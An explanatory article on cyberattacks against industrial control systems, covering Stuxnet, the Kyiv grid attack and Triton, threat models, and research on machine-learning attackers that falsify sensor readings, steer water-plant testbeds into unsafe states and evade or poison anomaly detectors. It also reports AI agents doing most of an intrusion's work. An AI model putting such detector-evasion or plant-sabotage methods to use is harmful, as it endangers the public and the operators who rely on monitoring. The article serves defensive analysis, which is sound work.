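# AI attackers and industrial control systems: the threat and the debate over offensive research

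## How industrial control systems work and how they have been attacked

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers, machinery and software that run a physical process, such as generating power, treating water, moving oil through a pipeline or assembling cars. An intruder who reaches one can spoil a production run, wreck a machine or cut the electricity to part of a city, which an intruder in an ordinary office network cannot do. A few attacks have had such effects. In the best-known of them, people studied the plant at length and wrote the attacking program's instructions in advance. Machine learning could produce attackers that work out some of their own actions, and people disagree about whether defenders should build such attackers to test their plants. Understanding the threat and the disagreement requires knowing how a plant works and why attacking one has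 taken so much labour.

### The control loop

In a simple hypothetical system, an electric pump fills a town's water tank. A sensor measures the depth of the water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. An engineer has given the PLC a target depth, called a set point, of 4 metres, with a margin of 20 centimetres either way so that the pump does not switch on and off all day. The PLC starts the pump when the depth falls below 3.8 metres, stops it when the depth rises above 4.2 metres, and leaves it as it was in between. Engineers call this a closed loop because the pump changes the water level, and the sensor's new readings determine what the PLC does next.

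An operator monitors the loop on a screen called the human-machine interface, which shows the depth and the state of the pump. The operator can also use it to change the set point or take over by hand. A database called the data historian stores the readings and commands, so staff can look back over a month of records to find out why the pump is wearing out. A real plant has many such loops, and the result of one may set the target for another. One PLC may serve hundreds of devices. The loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency.

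Where a failure could hurt people, a plant often also has a safety system, which is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when readings cross a set limit. For the tank, this might be a second sensor near the rim, with its own logic, that cuts power to the pump regardless of the PLC's commands. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from the other controls, though some modern designs connect the two. An overflow pipe, which has no computer to attack, would also protect the tank.

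An attacker can sabotage such a loop in two ways, which Cary and Cebul (2020) call direct and indirect manipulation in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A direct attacker commands the pump or rewrites the PLC's program. An indirect attacker falsifies the depth reading, so that a working PLC keeps filling a full tank. Either attacker also has to keep the staff from intervening. Shutting down their screens works only briefly, because a blank screen alerts them that something is wrong. Showing them false figures works for longer, but the figures have to stay believable while operators keep using the controls.

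### Old equipment that cannot stop

The computing in the control loop is called operational technology (OT), while a company's email, accounts and files run on information technology (IT). NIST puts the typical life of IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years, and some OT systems run for more than 20. Plants therefore contain equipment whose makers stopped issuing security fixes long ago.

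Even where a fix exists, installing it is slow. Office laptops can update automatically overnight, but in a plant both the vendor and the owner have to test an update thoroughly first, because even a small change in timing can disrupt a physical process. Then the owner has to schedule an outage, often days or weeks ahead. Restarting a machine, which is routine in an office, may be unacceptable when the machine is keeping a chemical reaction stable. Some controllers have too little memory for added security software, and for some no anti-malware product exists. An owner who installs another company's product without the vendor's approval can lose the vendor's support. These difficulties reflect plants' priorities, which are safety first and continuous operation second, whereas office security programmes usually put the confidentiality of data first.

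Known weaknesses can stay open for years, which makes plants look easy to attack. In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), Green, Krotofil and Abbasi noted that people had called exploiting these systems both easy and impossible. They accepted that many of the devices lack basic security, but argued that making a plant do something in particular is a separate and much harder problem than breaking into a device.

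### Two stages, and the cost of knowing the plant

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives the standard description of an attack on an industrial control system and divides it into two stages. In the first, espionage, the attacker usually enters through the office network, which holds a good deal of information about the plant, and looks for a way from there to the controls. In the second, the attacker develops an attack for that particular plant, tests it on similar equipment, delivers it and sets it off. Most of the development and testing happens where the defender can't see it, and may take so long that the attack comes well after the break-in. The attacker can skip much of the first stage if the owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet or a supplier has let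 the plant's files leak.

Many intrusions never get past espionage. The Havex malware collected information about control systems at thousands of sites over at least three years. Assante and Lee judged it a success at the first stage and knew of no evidence that its operators had gone on to the second. But spying can still disrupt a plant. Cary and Cebul mention a report that defenders discovered one copy of Havex in 2014 after it accidentally set off an emergency shutdown.

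The second stage requires process comprehension, a term Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined for knowing a plant well enough to predict the physical effects of changing it. For the water tank, the attacker would have to find out which value on the network is the depth, whether it is in metres or per cent, how fast the tank fills, whether anything besides the PLC can stop the pump, and what the operator sees in the meantime. Green and colleagues studied this on a testbed, a small working copy of an industrial process built for research, and found that no single source contained all the information. An attacker had to gather design documents and configuration files from several places and interpret them together. They concluded that an attacker who didn't do this was unlikely to cause more than disruption that staff would detect at once. They also expected attackers to have to repeat the work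 at every site, since even waterworks of the same type differ in scale, in the age of their equipment and in how their engineers set them up.

When a testbed's own designers play the attacker, the exercise can show what kind of knowledge an attack requires, but not how long an outsider would need to acquire it. Past operations give a rough idea. Cary and Cebul put the longest stay inside a target before an attack at about seven months. Defenders start with much of this knowledge. Niskin (2025), who still uses the two-stage model in *Webs of Deception*, points out that the people who maintain a plant often live near it, while a foreign intruder has to map it from a computer on another continent.

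Attackers who want a precise physical effect must make this effort. An attacker who only wants to encrypt a company's files for ransom, or wipe the computers that run a plant, may need little more than access. Assante and Lee likewise rank crude disruption as far easier than manipulating a process in a planned way.

### Stuxnet, Kyiv and Triton

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The attackers had to know the plant about as well as its own engineers did. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, an analysis of the code and the plant, argued that nobody could have got that knowledge from network traffic and computer settings alone, and Cary and Cebul cite reports that the attackers tested the code on real enrichment machinery. The plant's network reportedly had no outside connection, so an infected laptop or memory stick probably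 carried the malware in. It then ran by itself, spreading between computers, recognising the controllers it was built for and starting its sabotage when preset conditions held. This independence left the attackers with less control, and Langner found that they had no technical means of calling the attack off. He also found two very different versions of the malware. The earlier one used the centrifuges' own protection system to sabotage them and was about ten times as complex as the later one, which interfered with the speed of the rotors and which alert staff might have noticed by ear. How much damage either version did is uncertain. Langner estimated that the attack set Iran back two years and thought the attackers had wanted slow attrition all along, though he granted that no outsider knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected. Iran kept thousands of spare centrifuges, and the Institute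 for Science and International Security reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that the plant's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, which obscures any effect the malware had.

In December 2016 attackers opened every circuit breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv and blacked out part of the Ukrainian capital. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, reconstructed the operation from logs and recovered files. The intruders were in the grid operator's office network by October at the latest, and perhaps as early as January. They reached the control network at the start of December and spent about two weeks surveying it before installing their malware, Crashoverride. They did this work by hand, using stolen passwords, small helper scripts and methods that Slowik thought a junior security tester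 would recognise. The malware then ran automatically. It began switching the breakers at a time written into its code, and a second component was set to destroy files two hours later to hamper recovery. Automating the switching was new, since the attackers who had blacked out part of Ukraine a year earlier had not left it to malware. Parts of Crashoverride depended on information its developers had already collected. Other parts, as Cary and Cebul describe them, made up for missing information by guessing device names until some responded. Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, reported that operators restored power within about an hour, although Cary and Cebul write of several hours. In a later reassessment for the industrial security company Dragos, Slowik argued that the blackout was only the first step and that the likely aim was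 physical destruction, because the malware also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it.

The third case, Triton, was malware that struck an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017 and targeted its safety system. The attackers had to write code for a specialised device designed to react when something goes wrong, and they made a mistake. According to Cary and Cebul, the error pushed the safety system into its fail-safe state, which shut the plant down briefly and without lasting damage. Had the code worked, the attackers would have gained access to the safety controllers and could then have caused physical harm. On this account, the automated part was the code for getting into the controllers, and what the attackers meant to do next never became apparent in the plant's operation. About 18,000 other sites used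 the same device, but the malware could not have worked at them without modification.

### Scripted attacks

All three were scripted attacks, meaning that people fixed their actions and branches beforehand. A script can be elaborate. Stuxnet checked that it had found the right configuration before it acted, and Crashoverride could look for devices that its developers had never listed. But people had written all of those checks and the responses to their outcomes in advance, so the programs could not come up with a response to a situation no one had planned for.

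This makes scripts brittle. Suppose someone uses stolen drawings to write an attack on the water tank, planning to hold the operator's screen at "4" while the pump keeps running. If the drawings predate a new sensor that reports how full the tank is as a percentage, the screen will show a tank that is 4 per cent full, and an alarm will go off. If the utility has added a second pump, or an operator has switched the first one to manual for a repair, the attack will do nothing. Triton was brittle in another way. The plant may have been just what the attackers expected, but their own code was faulty, and the safety system responded to the fault by shutting the plant down, as it was designed to do. OT changes slowly, which helps attackers somewhat because their scripts stay valid for longer.

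Experts disagree about how far a script written for one plant threatens others. Langner warned in 2013 that Stuxnet's tactics were generic even though its target was specific, that later attackers would not need the resources of a state, and that the method behind it "can ultimately be implemented in algorithms". Cary and Cebul regard the unique layout of each plant as a natural barrier to repeating an attack elsewhere, but an incomplete one, because ten companies held 67 per cent of the world market for factory automation in 2019 and experience with one maker's equipment carries over to other sites that use it. These views are partly compatible, because tactics and pieces of code do transfer between plants, while knowledge of which valve matters, and what happens when it closes, mostly does not. Attackers have had to acquire that knowledge again for each target, and this is the work that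 a learning-based attacker, whether a model trained on one plant or a general-purpose language model with software tools, would have to reduce. Crashoverride automated some of the easier half of this work by guessing, without machine learning. It could find a breaker that its developers had not listed, but they still had to predict what opening it would do to the grid.

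## What analysts expected machine learning to change

Machine learning helps attackers only where it gives them something they lack. A state agency with its own engineers, a criminal gang seeking a ransom and a former employee with a grudge lack different things. Security researchers therefore start with a threat model, a description of the attacker they have in mind.

### The parts of a threat model

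A threat model for an industrial control system covers the attacker's goal, knowledge of the plant, access to its systems, resources such as money and staff, and ability to adapt to unexpected events. These factors can vary independently. *An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2020) illustrates this with made-up profiles that score knowledge from 0 to 10. A cybercriminal scores 5, an insider 7 and a nation state 9, though the insider has only a tiny fraction of the state's budget. *Fuzzy approach on modelling cyber attacks patterns on data transfer* (2019) gives knowledge more weight than resources or motivation in its scoring scheme.

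*Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) ranks attackers by how much they know about an energy system, from nothing to its model, its algorithms and every measurement on the grid. It also considers how many failed attempts an attacker can risk. That matters for machine learning because some methods learn by trial and error, and an intruder in a working plant has little room for mistakes.

*ProvICS* (2026), which proposes a way of detecting intrusions, assumes an attacker who wants to disrupt or destroy the process, can already reach the network, knows the standard industrial protocols (the rules by which equipment exchanges messages) and can run a campaign from reconnaissance through to physical damage. These assumptions are reasonable for testing a detector, which starts working once somebody is inside. But the people behind Stuxnet and Crashoverride had to work for much of what this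 attacker already has, so a study that starts from these assumptions can't show how many people could become such an attacker.

People have done most of the adapting in past attacks. *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) notes that attackers change their methods over time, for example by working slowly to avoid notice. In the operations against Natanz and Kyiv, people made such changes between versions of the malware or between attacks. Learning-based attack software would do some of this adapting itself.

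### A script, a trained model and an agent compared

A learning-based attacker can be either a trained attack model or a language-model agent. A trained attack model is fitted to data from one process, or to a simulation of it, in order to attack that process. A language-model agent is a general-purpose AI model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal.

The scripted attack on the water tank failed because the new sensor reported a percentage instead of metres. A model trained on records from before the replacement would probably fail in a similar way. A model trained on later records could produce believable percentages without containing any information about what a percentage is. An agent might find the order for the new sensor in the maintenance files and work out the units, as a person would, or it might overlook the file.

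| | Scripted attack | Trained attack model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Its authors build it into the code | People express it as a quantity for the model to optimise | People state it in words, and the agent chooses steps towards it |
| Knowledge | Comes from people who studied the plant, plus whatever the built-in checks find | Comes from one plant's records or a simulation, and omits whatever those omit | Broad knowledge of computing and engineering, but the agent must still find out the facts of the plant |
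| Access | Someone must get it onto the right network, after which it may run alone | Someone must first obtain the data, then reach the readings or commands | Needs a route into the plant and a connection to the computers that run the model |
| Resources | Months of expert work on each target | The same experts, machine-learning skill and enough data | The developer has already paid for the training, so the user pays mainly to run it |
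| Ability to adapt | Follows only the branches its authors foresaw | Copes with conditions like those in its data, and may need retraining if the plant changes | Can read an error and try something else, but may lose its way in a long operation |
| Still needs from people | Study of the plant, all planning and all code | Theft of data, code for the equipment, placement and calibration | A goal, tools, and help with important decisions and with recovery from mistakes |

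The entries for the agent are the most likely to go out of date. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* said the International AI Safety Report 2026 had concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. AI's largest role at that point was in preparing attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*. However, according to ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI safety report flags escalating threats*, one AI developer had already reported in November 2025 that an attacker used its models for 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in an intrusion, leaving people only the critical decisions.

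These findings are compatible, because the remaining 10 or 20 per cent of the effort may include the decisions that everything else depends on. Models have also improved quickly since the beginning of 2026. But a share of the effort in an intrusion is a poor guide to the second stage of an attack on a plant, which depends on understanding the plant's physical process.

### What Cary and Cebul predicted in 2020

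Cary and Cebul wrote in November 2020, before language-model agents, when there was little public research on attacking industrial plants with machine learning. They assumed attackers would train their own models and expected these models to help in three ways.

The first expected change was that attackers who had stolen a plant's operating records could train a model of the process and rehearse attacks on their own computers. They would have to gather as much material as before but would spend less time piecing it together, which Green and colleagues had found so laborious. Cary and Cebul drew on an experiment in which records from the data historian were enough to build a usable model of a water treatment testbed. Commercial simulation tools could not build a model from such records alone, probably because their makers sell them to plant owners, who already have the other information.

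A model built this way can represent only what the historian recorded. The tank's overflow pipe sends no data, so a simulated tank might overflow when the real one would drain. Cary and Cebul pointed out that the testbed in the experiment lacked such mechanical protections. An attacker who rehearsed on the model could therefore become overconfident.

The second use Cary and Cebul described was indirect manipulation, in which a trained model produces false sensor readings that cause harm but stay close enough to normal to avoid an alarm. They saw two limits. A more sensitive alarm, or a process that normally runs far from its danger point, might leave no false reading that is both harmful and believable. The damage would also be limited to the equipment that one PLC controls. Attacking several PLCs together would require the models to exchange messages, and engineers would notice if two machines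 with no reason to communicate began to do so. Cary and Cebul thought this coordination problem might be insurmountable.

The third use was deceiving an anomaly detector, which is software that raises an alarm when readings or network traffic depart from normal. Some detectors use machine learning themselves, and Cary and Cebul expected more to do so. An attacker could feed such a detector false data to hide a simultaneous ordinary attack, or could set off so many false alarms that staff lower the detector's sensitivity or stop paying attention. Cary and Cebul compared the second tactic with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a flood of alarms made it harder for operators to understand what was happening.

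### Why they expected only strong attackers to gain

Cary and Cebul predicted that machine learning would improve only attackers who were already skilled. An attacker with an excellent model of a plant would still have to extract the plant's data, write code for its equipment's proprietary protocols and install that code at the right points in the network. Building the model would also take machine-learning skill. They therefore expected the technology to save work only for states that could already attack industrial systems.

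Those states could expect fewer failures, quicker preparation and attacks that stayed hidden for longer. Cary and Cebul worried that greater confidence of success might lead them to attack more often. They did not expect every capable attacker to use machine learning, since some would lack the skill and others would prefer malware that they could adapt to several sites, even if its effects were less certain. But they thought that the growing number of connected devices in factories might eventually produce more data than attackers could interpret without it. Their first recommendation to defenders was to protect the data historian, whose records can help engineers work out why a pump is wearing out. An attacker could use a month of the same records to train a model of the tank.

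The argument is persuasive for trained attack models but less so for language-model agents, because they can write code and explain protocols, and somebody else has already trained them. This removes or reduces two of the obstacles Cary and Cebul's argument relied on. The attacker still has to get into the plant, learn how that particular process behaves and deal with protections that have no network connection. Whether agents overturn the prediction therefore depends on what was holding weak attackers back. An agent could help them a great deal if they lacked programming skill, but if they didn't understand the process, the agent would have to supply that understanding as well.

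Some later predictions concern only the break-in. *(Gen)AI vs (Gen)AI in Industrial Control Cybersecurity*, an undated MIT poster by Zhang, Pal and Siegel, predicts that generative AI will find and use well-known weaknesses in old equipment, exploit default passwords and write deceptive emails to poorly trained staff. It also predicts that the growing links between office and plant networks will give the AI more places to look. The poster reports no measurements, but its reasoning is plausible, since plants do leave known weaknesses open for years. If it is right, weak attackers will get inside more often, though Cary and Cebul could still be right about what happens next.

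### Learning about the plant as a form of attack

A later survey put the gathering of knowledge at the centre. Sá, Prado and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures*, a book chapter that they reposted in 2025, call an attack intelligent when it uses knowledge acquired about the target to become stealthier, more accurate or better at choosing its next action. They sort attacks on OT into three classes:

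- Denial of service stops the physical process or destroys the plant in a short time.
- Service degradation leaves the process running but makes it less efficient, wears out the equipment or lowers the quality of the product.
- Cyber-physical intelligence collects information from the control loop and may use algorithms to learn how the plant and its controllers behave.

"Service" here means the physical process, so a denial-of-service attack on the water tank would leave the town without water even if every computer at the utility still worked. Sá and colleagues group attacks by effect, whereas Cary and Cebul had grouped them by what machine learning does for the attacker. They also treat learning about the plant as an attack in its own right, which prepares for the other two.

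Their classification also explains why stealth is difficult. Interfering with a control loop at random may achieve nothing or have an unintended effect. Degrading a process slowly requires accurate knowledge of it, because a clumsy attempt can stop the process and reveal the attack. An attacker who only listens is hard to detect but may learn little while the plant runs steadily. Disturbing the plant to see how it responds is a faster way to learn but risks detection. Either way, the attacker's model of the plant may become useless once the plant changes.

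Sá and colleagues disagree with Cary and Cebul about who will benefit from AI. Sá's group expects it to make sophisticated attacks more common, because attackers with limited knowledge could rely on tools that do the learning and some of the decision-making. The group sees this as continuing a long trend in which attacks have grown more sophisticated while attackers have needed to know less.

The chapter's evidence supports part of this. Its summary of attacks on physical systems covers nine studies from 2017 to 2022. Four targeted an electric motor and two targeted a battery storage system. Sá was an author of eight of the nine. The studies indicate that software can learn a useful model of some equipment from little prior information. But specialists did the work, so the studies do not show whether a novice could repeat it at a plant.

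The disagreement depends largely on what attackers can share with one another. Cary and Cebul picture each attacker building a model from scratch, while Sá and colleagues picture expertise packaged into a tool. A skilled group could share its training software, but a new plant needs new data, and somebody has to get inside to collect them. A language-model agent is easier to reuse because the same general model can start work at any site, but it starts without information about that site.

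### Factories compared with utilities

An attacker usually gains most from a utility by cutting off its service, because losing power or water puts pressure on a whole population. A factory gives an attacker more ways to gain. Stopping the line costs the owner money every hour, which helps an extortionist. Slightly spoiling the product may harm the company for longer than a stoppage would, if nobody notices until customers complain. A factory may also hold recipes, designs or machine settings that a competitor wants. *Fuzzy approach on modelling cyber attacks patterns on data transfer* includes an "industrial spy" among its attackers, a well-equipped specialist who wants either to obtain confidential data or to sabotage a competitor.

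Machine learning would help with some of these goals more than others. Stealing a recipe requires access to the right files, and stopping a line may require only crude disruption. Spoiling quality without detection is closest to what Cary and Cebul described, because the attacker has to know how far a reading can drift before an alarm sounds or an inspector rejects the batch. Sá and colleagues would call this kind of attack service degradation.

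Factories also vary more than utilities. Cary and Cebul note that two factories making the same product may have very different control systems because their layouts, government rules and equipment makers differ. Waterworks and power grids also differ from site to site, but a circuit breaker does much the same job in any grid, and Cary and Cebul thought attackers could use Crashoverride against other grids after substantial changes. Knowledge of a brewery is little help in attacking a battery factory, which makes automated learning more attractive to someone who wants to attack many factories. This variation also means that a model trained on one factory will probably be less useful at the next.

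The danger to the public is usually greater at a utility than at a factory. Households have no other piped water supply, and tampering with treatment could make people ill. Cary and Cebul mention a reported attempt to change chlorine levels at an Israeli waterworks. When a factory stops, the loss falls mainly on its owner, workers, suppliers and customers. Exceptions include plants that handle dangerous chemicals or make food and medicines, where a hidden fault in the process could injure people far from the site.

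### The stoppage at Asahi

The Japanese drinks company Asahi lost production to a cyberattack in 2025, without any reported interference with its brewing equipment. Asahi's *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026) describes the attack in unusual detail. An intruder got into the company's network about ten days before the attack, exploited a password weakness and explored its servers, mostly outside working hours. On 29 September the intruder released ransomware that encrypted several servers and some office computers. Asahi found the problem at about seven in the morning and isolated its data centre four hours later. It also cut the network linking some 300 sites to stop the attack from spreading.

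This containment shut down every system in the data centre, including those for orders and shipping. Staff took orders by telephone, and sales agents visited customers in person. RTÉ reported that the attack did not directly affect production at Asahi's 30 Japanese factories, but it had to stop because of the wider failure. Six factories restarted the following week, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s Asahi Aims to Restore Logistics by February Following Cyberattack* (2025). Electronic ordering resumed only in December, and deliveries returned to normal by February 2026.

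Asahi's October to December revenue fell to just over 80 per cent of the previous year's level in brewing and around 70 per cent in soft drinks. BeverageDaily's *Asahi profit dips after Japan cyberattack, Europe weather woes* (2026) gives a much smaller loss, which the company estimated at about 5 billion yen in revenue and 2 billion yen in profit. That estimate accompanied results for the first nine months of the year, which ended the day after the attack, so it probably leaves out most of the loss.

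Nothing in Asahi's account suggests that the attacker understood the brewing process, reached a PLC or used machine learning. The factories stopped because a modern factory needs orders, stock records and deliveries as well as working machines.

An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) a month earlier did more economic damage but is a less certain example. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit funded by the insurance industry, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). Most of the cost came from lost output at JLR and its suppliers. According to JLR's *Annual Report 2026*, the company shut down its systems as a precaution, restarted production on 8 October and was back to normal by mid-November.

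JLR had not publicly described the attack when the Centre made its estimate, so the researchers had to work from assumptions, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reported the Centre's warning that the cost could be higher if the attack had significantly affected operational technology. Outsiders therefore could not rule out damage to the factories' own controls.

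A ransom gang that can stop a factory by breaking into its data centre has little reason to learn how the factory's physical process works, with or without machine learning. Language-model agents might make such break-ins cheaper and so cause more stoppages, even if nobody uses a model of a plant to rehearse an attack or falsifies a sensor reading. A rise in stoppages would therefore be weak evidence of whether the predictions of 2020 were right.

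### Putting the predictions to the test

Cary and Cebul did not set out their expectations as formal tests, but each implies something that researchers or investigators could look for:

- If rehearsal works, a model trained on a plant's records should predict what an attack will do to the real equipment. A fair test would include the safety systems and mechanical protections that such a model may miss.
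- False readings should do limited harm, confined to the equipment under one PLC and dependent on how much the alarms tolerate. A trained model that coordinated several PLCs unnoticed would show that Cary and Cebul had underestimated the method.
- An attacker with data from the plant should be able to deceive a machine-learning anomaly detector. The practical importance of this depends on how much data the attacker needs and on whether other protections still work.
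- Skilled attackers should need less preparation than the seven months or so of the longest known case. Investigators could check this against the dates of future intrusions, though one fast operation might have other causes.
- Strong attackers should gain and weak ones should not. Sá and colleagues expect weak attackers to gain too.

The last prediction matters most for how many people could pose a threat. The clearest evidence against it would be a case in which someone without industrial expertise used AI to cause a planned physical effect at an unfamiliar plant. Breaking into a badly protected device or stopping production by encrypting office computers would not be enough, because attackers could do both without AI in 2020. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence for the prediction, since operators might blame worn equipment for damage caused by a hidden attack.

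## Experiments with models trained to attack one process

Researchers had begun testing some of these ideas with trained attack models before Cary and Cebul wrote. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and many rely on a single plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, each with its own PLC. Its operating records are available online, so groups without a plant can use them.

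### Steering a water plant into unsafe states

*Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences* (Chen, Poskitt and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to generate attacks for testing defences, so that experts don't have to invent a new set by hand for every plant. The researchers used the Singapore treatment testbed and another that imitates a city's water distribution network. For each, they trained a model to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and a proposed setting of the pumps and valves. Search software tried many settings on the model, picked the one whose predicted result came closest to a chosen unsafe state, such as an overflowing tank, and applied it to the real equipment.

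The model is useful because trying settings on the plant itself is slow. The treatment testbed's equipment has about 67 million combinations of settings, and trying each for one minute would take more than 120 years. *Active Fuzzing for Testing and Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a later study on the same testbed, called blind search ineffective for this reason.

Chen and colleagues used the models to drive the two plants into 27 different unsafe states. Water flows left their safe range within seconds, while tanks took about 5 to 15 minutes to overflow. Six of the states were missing from an established set of attacks designed by experts. A few tank levels moved towards their limits but didn't reach them in the 20 minutes allowed, perhaps because the records contained too few relevant examples. The team left out water chemistry because the testbeds ran on clean mains water whose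 acidity barely changed, so the experiment doesn't cover tampering with the treatment itself.

For comparison, the team also set the pumps and valves at random, without a model. According to the published results, this reached 9 of the 27 states, so a third of them needed no machine learning. The comparison also favours the model somewhat, because the team tried only ten random settings but ran the guided search ten times for every target. The model's advantage was clearest in the distribution network, where the aim was to cut off one customer without disturbing the other five. Random settings never achieved this, whereas the model did so for all six customers, but only when the team paired it with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates.

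In the original study, the team produced 27 kinds of unsafe state on physical equipment, most of which were not overflows. Cary and Cebul instead described the result as 27 attacks that overflowed a simulated tank and then also worked on the testbed. The software's model predicted only a short way ahead, and the software monitored the plant's live readings and searched again whenever progress stopped, rather than rehearsing whole attacks in advance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that operating records can help an attacker who is monitoring the plant steer it into a dangerous state. It is weaker evidence for Cary and Cebul's first prediction, in which the attacker rehearses the attack away from the plant before carrying it out.

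The attacker in the experiment also had many advantages. Chen and colleagues designed their method for a plant's own engineers, so they assumed complete operating records (7 days for one plant and 14 for the other) and knowledge of every sensor's safe range. They also assumed the attacker could read all the sensors, command any pump or valve and block the PLCs' own commands. A single program commanded the equipment of every PLC, which avoided the coordination problem that Cary and Cebul had expected.

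Even this attacker could not reach any unsafe state undetected when the treatment testbed's rule-based monitoring system was running all its checks. The system checks whether the readings make sense together, for example whether water is flowing through a valve that is supposed to be open. In an earlier contest, it had detected 14 of 16 attacks on the process by experienced practitioners. The attacker succeeded twice when the team left on only the checks on the physics of the process and turned off those comparing sensors with pumps and valves.

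Later work on the testbed produced far more attack patterns. *Attack Rules* (2021) reported more than 300,000 generated by machine learning, compared with 36 public ones designed by experts, and *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) studied the same plant. A large collection of patterns is useful for testing detectors, but the count measures how many patterns the software can generate, not how many different ways there are to harm the plant.

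### False readings

Cary and Cebul based their second prediction, about false sensor readings, on a 2017 experiment that used a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one model produces false data and a second tries to distinguish it from real data, so that each improves against the other. Here the second model stood in for the plant's detector. In a water treatment testbed, the false readings changed the chemical dosing and therefore the water quality. In a gas pipeline testbed, they made the pressure look low, so the controller raised it beyond the safe limit. Cary and Cebul report that neither attack set off the testbed's detector.

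Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave their attacker less information. Its neural networks had to learn to produce misleading readings without knowledge of how the plant behaved physically. Once trained, the networks worked in real time from current readings alone and caused large errors in the control system's estimate of the plant's state, without detection. But the attacker knew the internal settings that the control system used to make that estimate, which an outsider would have to steal. All the tests were simulations.

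### Deceiving the detector

In these experiments the attacker avoids an alarm by keeping the false readings close to normal. Other researchers have attacked the anomaly detector itself. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, distinguishes three methods. Evasion disguises malicious data so that a working detector accepts them. Poisoning corrupts the data from which the detector learns. Extraction uses repeated queries to work out how the detector decides, which can help an attacker prepare either of the other two attacks.

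Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, used records from the Singapore testbed to study how attackers could evade detection. Their detector predicted each reading and raised an alarm when its accumulated prediction error passed a threshold. To hide an attack, they altered further readings until the error fell below that threshold. Some attempts failed because of ordinary sensor noise. The method also assumed full knowledge of the detector, and an intruder without that knowledge would first have to steal or reconstruct the detector.

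*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) shows a practical difficulty with this kind of research. The researchers had no access to the testbed, and its records of past attacks contained only the false readings, not the true ones the attackers had replaced. The researchers therefore recreated seven of the attacks by altering records of normal operation.

Recorded data can show whether a detector would accept false sensor readings, but not how the plant would respond to them. If an attacker makes a tank look empty, the PLC starts the pump, the real level rises, and other sensors register the extra flow. In a recording, the pump stays off. A detector might therefore catch an attack in a running plant that it would miss in recorded data.

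### The cost of a stricter detector

A plant can limit what an attacker can do undetected by making its detector more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. Suppose the town's water tank has a detector that checks the readings once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. If 0.1 per cent of those checks raise a false alarm, the staff get about 526 a year, or ten a week. Investigating them at 20 minutes each takes about 175 hours a year.

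Suppose the utility learns that an attacker could falsify the depth by 10 centimetres without triggering an alarm, so it halves the tolerance. The detector will catch smaller falsifications, but ripples on the water and sensor noise will also exceed the tolerance more often. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 per cent, the staff will get 5,256 false alarms a year, or about 14 a day. Investigating them would take about 1,750 hours a year, which is roughly one person's full-time job. The staff may well start closing alarms without investigating them.

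Results on test data can make this problem look smaller than it is, because the data contain so many attacks. According to *SRLR* (2025), a study of attack detection, about 12 per cent of the test records from the Singapore plant contain attacks. If a detector flagged 90 per cent of these attack records and 0.1 per cent of the normal ones, more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. But the town's tank might be attacked only once in a year, for an hour. The same detector would then raise 54 real alarms and about 526 false ones over the year, so fewer than one in ten would be real.

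A detector can ease the trade-off by waiting for several suspicious checks in a row before it raises an alarm. This removes many false alarms but gives the attacker more time and may miss short disturbances. A utility can also add simple checks of a different kind, such as comparing the tank's rising level with the flow through the pump. An attacker then has to falsify several readings consistently, as in the Singapore testbed.

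### A learned attacker against a greedy one

These experiments don't show how much the attacker gains from learning rather than from access. In *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bhattacharya, Ramachandran and colleagues at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Michigan State University compared learned attackers with a simpler one. They wanted to automate adversary emulation, the authorised imitation of an attacker's behaviour to help defenders find weaknesses. Teams of experts normally plan these exercises by hand, which is slow and expensive. The laboratory later pursued the same aim with Claude, a language model.

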